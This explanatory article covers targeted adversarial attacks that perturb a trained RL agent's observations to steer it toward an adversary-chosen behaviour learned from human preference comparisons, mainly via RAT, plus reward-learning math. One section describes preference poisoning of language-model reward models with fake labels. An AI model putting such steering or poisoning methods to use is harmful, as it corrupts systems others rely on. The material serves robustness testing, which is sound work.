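# Learning an adversary's target behaviour from human preference comparisons

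## What is an adversary's target behaviour, and how can it be specified?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and a numerical score measures how well it did. These agents play video games and control simulated robots. Most of them use neural networks, and small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can produce badly wrong outputs. The adversary is the party that makes such changes, and the victim is the trained agent whose behaviour the adversary tries to change.

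Much of the early work on these attacks measured how far an adversary could lower the victim's score. Later work examines whether an adversary can make the victim do one particular thing, called the target behaviour. Aside from the tampering itself, this requires someone to specify the target behaviour in a form that an algorithm can use, and many behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to write down. One solution is to show a judge two short clips of behaviour at a time, ask which is closer to what the adversary wants, and learn the target from the answers.

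### What the agent does and what the adversary can alter

At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. For a robot arm, the state might consist of the joint angles, their speeds and the positions of nearby objects. The agent picks an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. After every action the agent receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number that usually comes from code the designer wrote. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, or episode, and the return is the total reward along it, with later rewards usually counting a little less:

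$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct at each step. The reward alone specifies the task, so anything the designer leaves out of it has no direct influence on what the agent learns.

In the attacks at issue here, the victim's training is over and its policy stays fixed. The adversary cannot rewrite the network or move the robot. It can alter only what the victim observes. At each step it replaces the true state $s_t$ with a slightly different $\tilde{s}_t$; the victim chooses its action from $\tilde{s}_t$, and the environment then carries on from the true state:

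$$\|\tilde{s}_t - s_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad a_t \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy, $P$ is the rule by which the environment changes, and $\epsilon$ is the adversary's budget, the largest change it may make to the victim's observation at one step. On a camera image, a small $\epsilon$ means faint speckle, and on a robot's sensors it means slightly wrong readings. The budget also limits which behaviours the adversary can induce, because the adversary influences the victim only through the victim's responses to altered observations. If no observation within $\epsilon$ of the true state would lead the victim to take some action, the adversary cannot induce that action at that step, even if it can specify the action precisely.

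*Adversarial Policies* (2019) questions whether direct tampering with observations is realistic. Real agents share their surroundings with other agents, including people, who can change what an agent observes only by acting in front of it. The paper's experiments therefore left the victim's observations untouched and trained an opponent against it in two-player simulated robot games. The opponent reliably won after less than 3% of the training steps used for the victim, without becoming a strong player in general. Its movements produced natural observations to which the victim responded badly, and the attack failed against a victim that could not see the opponent's position. Direct tampering is thus a strong assumption for predicting what an outsider could do to a deployed robot. It is easier to defend in a stress test, where the tester owns the robot and can feed it any readings.

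### Lowering a score and steering a behaviour

The first attacks on trained agents did not aim to produce a particular behaviour. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports the effects of small input perturbations on policies trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. All the policies were vulnerable, though those trained with two of the algorithms were somewhat more resistant. A perturbation designed against one policy also interfered with other policies trained on the same game.

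Attacking at every step is wasteful, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out. In Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is about to pass the paddle and hardly matters when it is at the far end of the screen. Their "strategically-timed attack" therefore measures how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst,

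$$c(s_t) = \max_{a} \pi(s_t, a) - \min_{a} \pi(s_t, a),$$

and perturbs the observation only when $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold. The perturbation aims to switch the victim from the action it most prefers to the one it least prefers. Across five Atari games this cost the victims as much reward as an attack at every step, with a quarter as many interventions.

An adversary of this kind needs no wishes of its own. It reads the victim's preferences off the victim's network and turns them upside down. In symbols, an untargeted attack looks for a way $\alpha$ of choosing the false observations that makes the victim's expected return as low as possible:

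$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

A targeted attack puts a different function in place of the victim's reward, one that scores how well each state and action fit the behaviour the adversary wants, and maximises it:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{\text{target}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Setting $r_{\text{target}} = -r$ gives the untargeted attack. The two attacks differ only in $r_{\text{target}}$, and the formula does not include a way to obtain that function.

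The difference matters in practice. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a robot whose job is to collect coins. An attack that lowers the robot's reward keeps it away from the coins, but an adversary or a safety engineer may be more interested in whether someone could steer it into a bomb. Suppose the robot earns one point per coin and its reward includes nothing else. It then scores zero whether it stands still or drives into the bomb without touching a coin. The untargeted attack gains nothing by steering it into the bomb, and does worse if the only route there leads past a coin. If the designer had included a large penalty for the bomb, minimising the reward would have led the robot straight there. The two kinds of attack can therefore coincide, but only where the designer foresaw the failure and penalised it. *RAT* argues more generally that rewards tend to be too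 generic to capture complex safety requirements. A tester who searches with the victim's own reward will tend to miss the failures that its designer never thought of.

Targeted and untargeted attacks also need different measures of success. The natural measure for an untargeted attack is how much reward the victim loses. This doesn't work for a targeted attack, because the victim can lose all its reward without ever doing what the adversary wanted. The natural measure there is the attack success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the victim ends up in the state that counts as the target behaviour.

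### Six ways to state a target

An adversary can state what it wants in several ways, and each presupposes something that it must already have.

- The victim's reward with its sign reversed: the adversary must know that reward, and gets a target only in the weak sense just described.
- A chosen state: the adversary must have a description or picture of the state, and some means of working out which actions lead to it.
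- A ready-made target policy: the adversary must possess an agent that already behaves as it wishes the victim to behave.
- Demonstrations: somebody, or some program, must be able to perform the behaviour while the adversary records it.
- A hand-written reward: the adversary must be able to express in code how good every state and action is.
- Comparisons: the adversary needs a supply of behaviour clips, and a judge who can tell which of two clips is closer to the target.

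Steering the victim to a chosen state is the oldest of the targeted forms. Lin and colleagues included an example, the "enchanting attack", in the same 2017 paper. The adversary picks a state $s_g$ that it wants the victim to reach $H$ steps later. It first plans a sequence of actions as if it had full control of the victim, using a video-prediction model to predict the screen after each candidate sequence. The planner samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screen is nearest to the target, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those. The adversary then perturbs the current observation to make the victim take the first action of the plan. After each step, it plans again from the new state in case the last perturbation failed. The attack brought victims to the target state more than 70% of the time.

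That is a good result for a difficult task, but the target is a single frame. A frame can specify where a run should end, but not how the victim should get there. No final frame would identify a limp or a habit of opening and closing a drawer. These experiments also used plain distance between images to measure closeness, and two screens that differ by a handful of pixels can represent quite different situations for the player.

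A target policy avoids both problems, since it specifies an action in every state. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) tried to lure an agent into consistently following a policy of the adversary's choice, and showed on Atari games that fixed masks added to the observations could control an agent as well as worsen its play. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020), the later version of this work, describes the target as "an outsider's policy" and stresses that the attack is computed in advance, which makes it fast enough for possible use in real time. A policy is the most convenient form of target for the adversary, because at each step it only needs to find a false observation that brings the victim's action close to the outsider's.

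Someone has to train the outsider, which takes either a reward for the target behaviour or demonstrations of it. A ready-made policy works well where one exists, say for another way of playing a popular game. If nobody has trained an agent to show the behaviour, the problem of specification remains, because someone must still specify the behaviour to train the outsider.

An adversary can specify a target behaviour directly with demonstrations or a hand-written reward, but both methods have drawbacks. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) use demonstrations in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, and call this whole family of attacks "behavior-targeted attacks". Whether an adversary can supply demonstrations depends a good deal on the body being controlled. A person can drive a wheeled robot into a bomb with a joystick, but hardly anyone could supply,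 many times a second, the torques that make a simulated four-legged machine walk on three legs.

A hand-written reward is used in attacks where the adversary pursues an aim over many steps, such as the one in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018). *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an attack of this type in which a neural network generates perturbations that lead the victim to maximise an adversarial reward. The survey adds that the attack requires complete information about the agent and its environment. The reward is easy to write for the bomb, because distance to the bomb is enough. A limp is harder, because the adversary's designer would have to decide which joint angles, at which moments and by how much, make a walk a limp. Any difference between the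 code and what the designer intended becomes part of the target.

### Why compare clips?

Comparisons are appealing because people can often recognise a behaviour that they can neither program nor perform. Someone who knows nothing about torques can watch two clips of a walking machine and say which looks more like limping. The judge does not have to score either clip, explain the choice, or understand the victim. An algorithm then fits a reward function to the answers, so nobody has to write one by hand.

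The method has two limitations. Each comparison has only three possible answers ("the first", "the second" or "equal") and gives at most about 1.6 bits of information, so specifying a subtle target takes many comparisons. The judge can also choose only between the clips shown. If neither robot goes near the bomb, the answer reveals little about the adversary's preferences about bombs. The adversary therefore needs access to the environment, or to a simulation of it, and a way to produce clips in which the target behaviour at least begins to appear.

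PALM ("preference-based adversarial manipulation"), submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, brought this idea into work on targeted attacks. It then developed into RAT, which Bai and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2025. RAT uses the same convenient form of target as Hussenot and his co-authors, a policy that names the wanted action in every state, but trains this "intention policy" from human preferences instead of assuming that it exists. At the same time, the adversary learns to push the victim's actions towards those of the intention policy, and a third component adjusts how much weight different stored experiences carry in the adversary's training.

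RAT does not need a ready-made target, but Yamabe and colleagues list it, along with the attack by Hussenot and his co-authors, among the methods that need white-box access. This means that the adversary can inspect the inside of the victim's network. Outsiders seldom have such access, but the team that built the agent always does. This fits the purpose Bai and colleagues state for RAT, which is to assess how robust trained agents are and help make them more robust. In such a test, the developers act as the adversary, comparing clips to describe a failure they fear and then checking whether small errors in the observations could cause it.

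### Preference poisoning is a different attack

Research on preference poisoning also involves comparisons and adversaries, so it is easy to confuse with learning an adversary's target behaviour. Many developers of language models learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the model on that reward. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) examines what happens when an attacker makes some of those choices. The attacker might create fake user accounts or compromise real ones, and submit answers that favour, for example, more harmful content. The developer takes these answers as honest, fits a reward to them and passes the attacker's preferences on to the model.

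In poisoning, the attacker corrupts labels from which someone else's system is still learning. In RAT, the labels belong to the adversary and express what it actually wants, and they never enter the victim's training, which finished before the attack began. Wrong labels therefore serve the attacker in poisoning but hinder the adversary in RAT, because they make its description of the target behaviour less accurate.

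## How do pairwise judgements become a reward function?

The usual method, which RAT also uses, comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It produces a learned reward $\hat r(s,a)$, which scores how well an action in a given state fits what the judge wants. This reward can serve as $r_{\text{target}}$ in a targeted attack.

### Collecting the labels

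Three processes run at the same time. An agent acts in the environment and produces trajectories. The algorithm cuts segments from these trajectories and shows them to a judge in pairs. A neural network learns from the judge's answers to score individual steps. The agent trains on the latest scores, so its behaviour keeps changing, and later pairs include behaviour that was absent from earlier ones.

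Christiano and colleagues showed each segment as a film clip one or two seconds long. The judge could pick the first clip, pick the second, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The algorithm discarded the pairs the judge declined to compare. For every other pair it stored the first clip's segment, $\sigma^1$, the second clip's, $\sigma^2$, and a label $\mu$ that records the answer. The label is $(1,0)$ if the first is better, $(0,1)$ if the second is better and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. Bai and colleagues use the same three labels.

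Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could give each clip a numerical score. They also tested the two formats without people, by fitting the network either to comparisons or to the true total reward of each segment. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the totals vary so much in size that they are hard for a network to predict. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

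The timing of the judge's answers also matters. In one test the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, and the network learned only part of the true reward. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. An adversary that labelled only an untrained robot's flailing would run a similar risk, because the learned reward would be unreliable for behaviour the robot learned later.

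### From labels to step rewards

The judge never labels a single step, so the method needs a rule that connects step rewards to choices between segments. The rule is to add up the predicted rewards in each segment and convert the difference into a probability:

$$\hat S_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t), \qquad \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat S_1}}{e^{\hat S_1} + e^{\hat S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat S_1 - \hat S_2)}}.$$

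The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Only the difference between the two segments' rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions for segments of equal length.

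Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the dataset $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big).$$

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the judge's actual choice, and large when it confidently predicted the opposite.

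The formula for $\hat P$ contains three assumptions about the judge:

- The choice depends only on the reward summed over each segment. What is about to happen when the clip ends has no influence.
- Every step counts equally, so a good moment is worth as much at the beginning of a clip as at the end.
- Mistakes become rarer as the gap between the sums grows. The judge picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the gap is 1, about 5% when it is 3, and less than 1% when it is 5.

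Christiano and colleagues didn't fully accept the last of these, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, so they replaced $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. This adjustment matters most for mistakes on easy pairs. If the gap is 10 and the judge accidentally picks the wrong segment, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and that one label can distort the reward considerably. The adjustment reduces the loss to about 3. Bai and colleagues don't include this adjustment in their loss for RAT. Their main experiments hardly needed it, because the labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the ground-truth reward of each segment and always answers correctly.

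### A worked example

Suppose the network's step rewards add up to 1.0 for the first segment and 0.0 for the second. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 0.731.$$

The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ if the judge prefers the first and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$ if the judge prefers the second. For a tie, the loss is the average, 0.813.

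Training then changes the step rewards in whichever direction reduces the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to any one step reward in the first segment is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} = \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(1),$$

and for a step in the second segment it is the same number with the opposite sign. The table shows the resulting push on each step reward, before multiplication by a small learning rate.

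| Label | Loss | Push on each step of the first segment | Push on each step of the second segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Second is better | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Equal | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 |

A label that contradicts the prediction changes the rewards 2.7 times as much as one that confirms it. A tie pulls the two reward sums together, because the loss for a tied pair is lowest when they are equal.

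### Which of the 50 steps mattered?

The slope above does not depend on $t$, so one label pushes all 50 step rewards in a RAT segment by the same amount, even if the judge chose the segment for something that happened in a single step. Working out which steps led to the judge's choice is called credit assignment, and a single comparison isn't enough to do it.

One of Bai and colleagues' tests shows the difficulty. The victim is a simulated robot arm trained to open a window, and the adversary wants it to close the window instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that at each step the arm either reaches for the handle, pushes the window shut, or hovers. Suppose also that each activity has a single reward, initially zero, and that the judge cares only about the window closing.

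The first pair compares a segment with 30 steps of reaching and 20 of pushing to a segment with 50 steps of hovering. The judge chooses the first segment, in which the window closes. The network had predicted a 0.5 probability that the judge would choose it, so the reward for every step in that segment gets an upward adjustment of 0.5. Pushing, the activity the judge cared about, gains a total of 10 over its 20 steps, while reaching, which only came before it, gains 15 over its 30.

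A different pair helps correct this. Both segments begin with 30 steps of reaching, then the arm pushes for 20 steps in one and hovers for 20 in the other. The judge prefers the segment with the push. Reaching appears equally often in both segments, so the label's effects on its reward cancel, while the reward for pushing rises and the reward for hovering falls. If the judge then calls 50 steps of reaching and 50 steps of hovering equal, that label pulls their rewards together. To fit all three answers well, the reward must be higher for pushing than for reaching or hovering, and about the same for those two.

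In real clips, no two reaches are identical, and nobody sorts the steps into activities. The network has to generalise by giving similar rewards to similar states and actions, so the cancellation is only approximate and requires many overlapping comparisons of varied clips. If the arm approached the handle from the left whenever the window closed, and only then, no comparison could show whether the judge wanted a closed window or an approach from the left.

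Shorter segments would make credit assignment easier, and with one-step segments the problem would disappear. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on their simulated robots and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. The network learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. Longer clips also suited the judges, who needed time to understand a scene before assessing it. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

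### Why train several reward networks?

Many different rewards can fit the same few labels, so RAT trains three reward networks together. Christiano and colleagues also used three by default, training each network on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The algorithm puts the three networks' outputs on a common scale and averages them to get $\hat r$.

The disagreement between the networks roughly measures how uncertain the reward still is given the labels. Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the judge will prefer the first segment of a pair. Their rewards are quite different but fit the existing labels about equally well, so the judge's answer would help to choose between them. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same, but all three rate the segments about equally good, so the answer would probably be less informative. To choose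 questions, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed the judge those on which the networks' predictions varied most.

They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue that such groups of networks quickly lose their diversity and represent uncertainty badly. In their two-dimensional navigation task, the networks learned similar rewards, and agents trained on them followed largely overlapping paths. A version in which each agent had its own reward network performed much like a method that did not model uncertainty. The feedback in these experiments was simulated, but the problem depends little on who gives the labels. The networks share a design and most of their data, so they can easily share a mistake. In the window example, all three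 could reward an approach from the left. Agreement among the networks is therefore weak evidence that the adversary has specified its target correctly, though strong disagreement is still a good reason to collect more labels.

### Do people judge clips by summed reward?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) think that people often do not prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward, while the coming crash lies outside the first clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

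Their alternative is that people judge how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}.$$

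In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, two agents start five steps away. One takes two steps straight towards the goal, and the other takes two steps directly away from it. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. The first agent has made no mistakes, so its regret is 0. The second is now seven steps away and will need nine steps in total instead of five, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that the first segment will be preferred with probability 0.98.

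Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, including what each event was worth, and then asked them to compare segments. After removing workers who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the worker's actual choice. The improvement was modest, and neither model predicted individual answers well. When labels were scarce, policies trained on the regret model's rewards reached near-optimal performance more often than those trained on the summed-reward model's. With the largest training sets, both models produced near-optimal policies.

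The regret model is also harder to use. It assumes that the judge can recognise good decisions, and $V^*$ changes whenever the learned reward changes, so in principle the algorithm must solve the whole task again at every update. Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation built from policies computed in advance, which is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a robot arm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes summed reward as appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it. The paper also points to contrastive preference learning, which avoids the repeated solving by using the regret model to learn a policy directly from the labels, without fitting a reward. That might suit cases where an adversary mainly needs a policy that shows the target behaviour.

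*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the judge compares behaviour by regret but the algorithm assumes the judge compares it by summed reward. The regret model has the same mathematical form as the summed-reward model, with the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, in place of the reward. An algorithm that fits a "reward" to the judge's labels will therefore tend to learn the advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others. In the ideal case, with a perfect fit and episodes of fixed length, treating the advantage as a reward does no harm, because a policy that maximises the advantage still takes the best actions.

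Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, still sum rewards but drop the assumption that every step counts equally. They argue that people respond strongly to remarkable moments and that earlier events influence how people judge later ones. Their network produces two numbers for each step, a reward $\hat r_t$ that depends on the segment up to that step and a weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole segment. The weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ then replaces $\hat S$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. This affects credit assignment, because a label's effect on a step's reward is now multiplied by the step's weight.

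Kim and colleagues tested the network on fixed datasets of robot behaviour that they labelled themselves. They compared it with two networks that weight every step equally, one that scores each step alone and one that also considers earlier steps. The table gives the resulting policies' average performance, as success rates for the robot arm and, for the rest, as scores on which expert performance is near 100.

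| Tasks | Ground-truth reward | Equal weights, each step alone | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gains are large in the mazes but small for the robot arm, and RAT mostly attacks robot-arm tasks. In two maze segments the researchers plotted, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, as one would hope. It is harder to tell how much the unequal weights contributed to the scores, because the Preference Transformer also differs in architecture from the equal-weight network with history.

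The case for a reward with memory is clearer. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips, and a reward that scored each step alone failed. Such a reward gives the first and second rotations the same score if the robot's position and speed are the same in both. An adversary whose target is a pattern over time, such as opening and closing a drawer exactly twice, would have the same problem with the standard method unless the state included a count.

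## How does the learned reward become an intention policy?

The action with the highest learned reward now may lead to low rewards later, so the reward alone doesn't show how to carry out the target behaviour. RAT therefore trains a separate agent to collect as much of the learned reward as possible over time, and this agent's policy is the intention policy. The agent controls the robot directly, and nobody tampers with its observations.

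### The PEBBLE loop

RAT trains this agent with a procedure that Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in *PEBBLE* (2021):

1. The agent explores for a while without any reward from the judge.
2. The judge compares a batch of segment pairs.
3. The algorithm refits the reward networks to the labels collected so far.
4. It recalculates the reward of every step in the agent's stored experience.
5. The agent updates its policy and gathers more experience until the next batch of comparisons is due. The loop then returns to step 2.

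The exploration phase deals with a practical problem. An untrained robot arm twitches at random, and a judge has little reason to prefer one clip of twitching to another. Lee and colleagues therefore begin by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \|s_t - s_t^{(k)}\|.$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ in the agent's memory. If the arm stays put, its states have many close neighbours and it receives little reward, so the agent learns to spread out over the states it can reach. In Lee and colleagues' experiments this phase lasted 10,000 steps. The phase ignores the target, so the arm may move to an empty corner as readily as to the window, but this exploration makes the judge's first clips more likely to include one in which the window moves.

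Step 4 is necessary because the reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which avoids outdated scores but discards a lot of data. PEBBLE keeps old experience in a replay buffer. When the reward changes, the record of what the robot did and what happened next stays accurate, so the algorithm only has to replace the scores. On a simulated four-legged walking task, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

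Bai and colleagues collect 128 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Each batch contains 12,800 steps of behaviour, more than twice what the robot has done since the previous batch, so many of the segments must overlap or come from older episodes. At this rate, the 9,000 labels that RAT uses on its most heavily labelled tasks take about 70 batches, or about 350,000 steps. The adversary trains during the same period, so its objective changes whenever the learned reward does.

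### Soft actor-critic

PEBBLE and RAT both update the policy with soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). The algorithm trains two kinds of network. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The actor is the policy, here the intention policy $\pi_I$.

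"Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \tau\, \mathcal H(\pi_I(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the agent values entropy compared with reward. The bonus keeps the agent exploring, and it encourages the agent to divide its probability between actions that are equally good.

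The critic learns by comparing its estimate for one step with the reward at that step plus its estimate for what comes next:

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big], \qquad \bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_I}\big[\bar Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi_I(a \mid s)\big].$$

The bar marks a slowly changing copy of the critic, which makes training more stable. Suppose the critic values a push on the window at 5.0, the learned reward for the push is 0.2, and the discounted value of the next state is 5.5. The target for the push is then 5.7, so the loss is $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and training raises the estimate toward 5.7. Over many updates, the value of a closed window spreads back to the movements that lead up to it.

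The actor's loss is

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_I}\big[\tau \log \pi_I(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The policy's loss falls when the policy gives more probability to actions that the critic rates highly, and rises when the policy puts too much probability on any one action.

The critic's loss uses the learned reward one step at a time, although the judge compared only whole segments. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch severely damages credit assignment. Their method updates the policy with estimates of how good whole segments are, and it beat existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and walking tasks. RAT still uses the reward step by step, so any error in how the reward networks divided credit among a segment's steps passes into the critic and then into the intention policy.

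### What the policy adds

The intention policy lets the adversary compare action probabilities in any state. If the adversary had only the reward, it would have to find out by trial and error which false observations eventually lead the victim to high scores.

Let $\tilde\pi_v(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the victim takes action $a$ when the true state is $s$ and the adversary has altered the observation. RAT measures the gap between the two policies with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

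$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi_v(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_I(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \sum_a \tilde\pi_v(a \mid s)\log\frac{\tilde\pi_v(a \mid s)}{\pi_I(a \mid s)}.$$

For continuous actions such as motor torques, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the intention policy pushes the window with probability 0.9 and hovers with 0.1, while the victim pushes with probability 0.2 and hovers with 0.8, the divergence is 1.36. If a false observation raises the victim's probability of pushing to 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.15.

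The order of the two policies in the formula matters because the divergence is large when the victim often does something the intention policy almost never does, but much smaller when the victim uses only some of the intention policy's options. For example, if the intention policy is equally likely to close a drawer by pushing its left or right side, a victim that always pushes the left side has a divergence of only 0.69. This order suits an adversary that wants the drawer closed and doesn't care how.

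The adversary trains to lower the average divergence over states from the replay buffer, with a weight $h(s)$ on each state:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[h(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi_v(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_I(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

When Bai and colleagues removed RAT's components one at a time, removing the intention policy reduced the attack success rate the most.

### Two policies share each episode

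The adversary can learn only about states in the replay buffer, so it matters which policy controls the robot during data collection. If the victim always had control, a poorly trained adversary would rarely steer it near the target. For example, a victim that opens windows might never bring the handle to a half-closed position, so the adversary could not learn which false observations make the victim push from there. If the intention policy always had control, the buffer would contain smooth runs towards the target but few of the awkward positions that a partly controlled victim reaches.

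RAT combines the two. At the start of an episode of $H$ steps, it draws a step $h$ uniformly at random from 0 to $H$. The victim acts on altered observations up to step $h$, and the intention policy controls the robot for the rest of the episode. Bai and colleagues adapted this idea from branched rollouts, a technique from research on agents that learn a model of their environment.

The handover helps both learners. The intention policy starts from positions the victim has produced, so it learns what to do from there. It then moves the robot to later stages of the target behaviour, so the adversary can practise on those states before it can steer the victim to them. The judge may also see clips of the target behaviour sooner.

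Without this arrangement, average success over five runs fell from 99% to 68% for one drawer-opening target and from 81% to 26% for one drawer-closing target. For two faucet targets, it fell from 84% to 57% and from 95% to 59%.

However, the mixture doesn't match a real attack, where the intention policy never takes over. In a 500-step episode, the victim is still in control at step 100 in about 80% of episodes, but at step 400 in only about 20%. The adversary therefore trains on relatively few examples of where the victim ends up after prolonged manipulation, when small deviations have had the most time to accumulate.

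### What if the victim stops obeying?

Imitating the intention policy is only a means to an end, since the adversary's real aim is a high total of learned reward. The two can be connected exactly under one assumption. For a given critic, soft actor-critic pulls the policy in each state towards

$$\pi_I(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the intention policy is exactly soft-optimal: it has this form, and $Q$ is the correct critic for it. Taking logarithms gives $\tau\log\pi_I(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - \tau\log Z(s)$. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

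$$\tau D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi_v\,\|\,\pi_I\big) = \tau\log Z(s) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tilde\pi_v}[Q(s,a)] + \tau\,\mathcal H(\tilde\pi_v)\Big).$$

The adversary's choice of observation does not affect $\tau\log Z(s)$, so lowering the divergence at a state is the same as raising the victim's expected Q-value plus an entropy term. In practice the equality is only approximate, because soft actor-critic restricts the policy to a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and updates each network before the other has finished training.

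RAT trains the weighting function $h(s)$ to reduce the actor's loss, with the victim's altered behaviour in place of the intention policy. Under the same assumption, that loss equals $\tau D_{\text{KL}} - \tau\log Z(s)$, so ranking the possible false observations at a state by loss gives the same order as ranking them by divergence. The weights can direct the adversary's effort to more important states, but they rely on the same Q-values.

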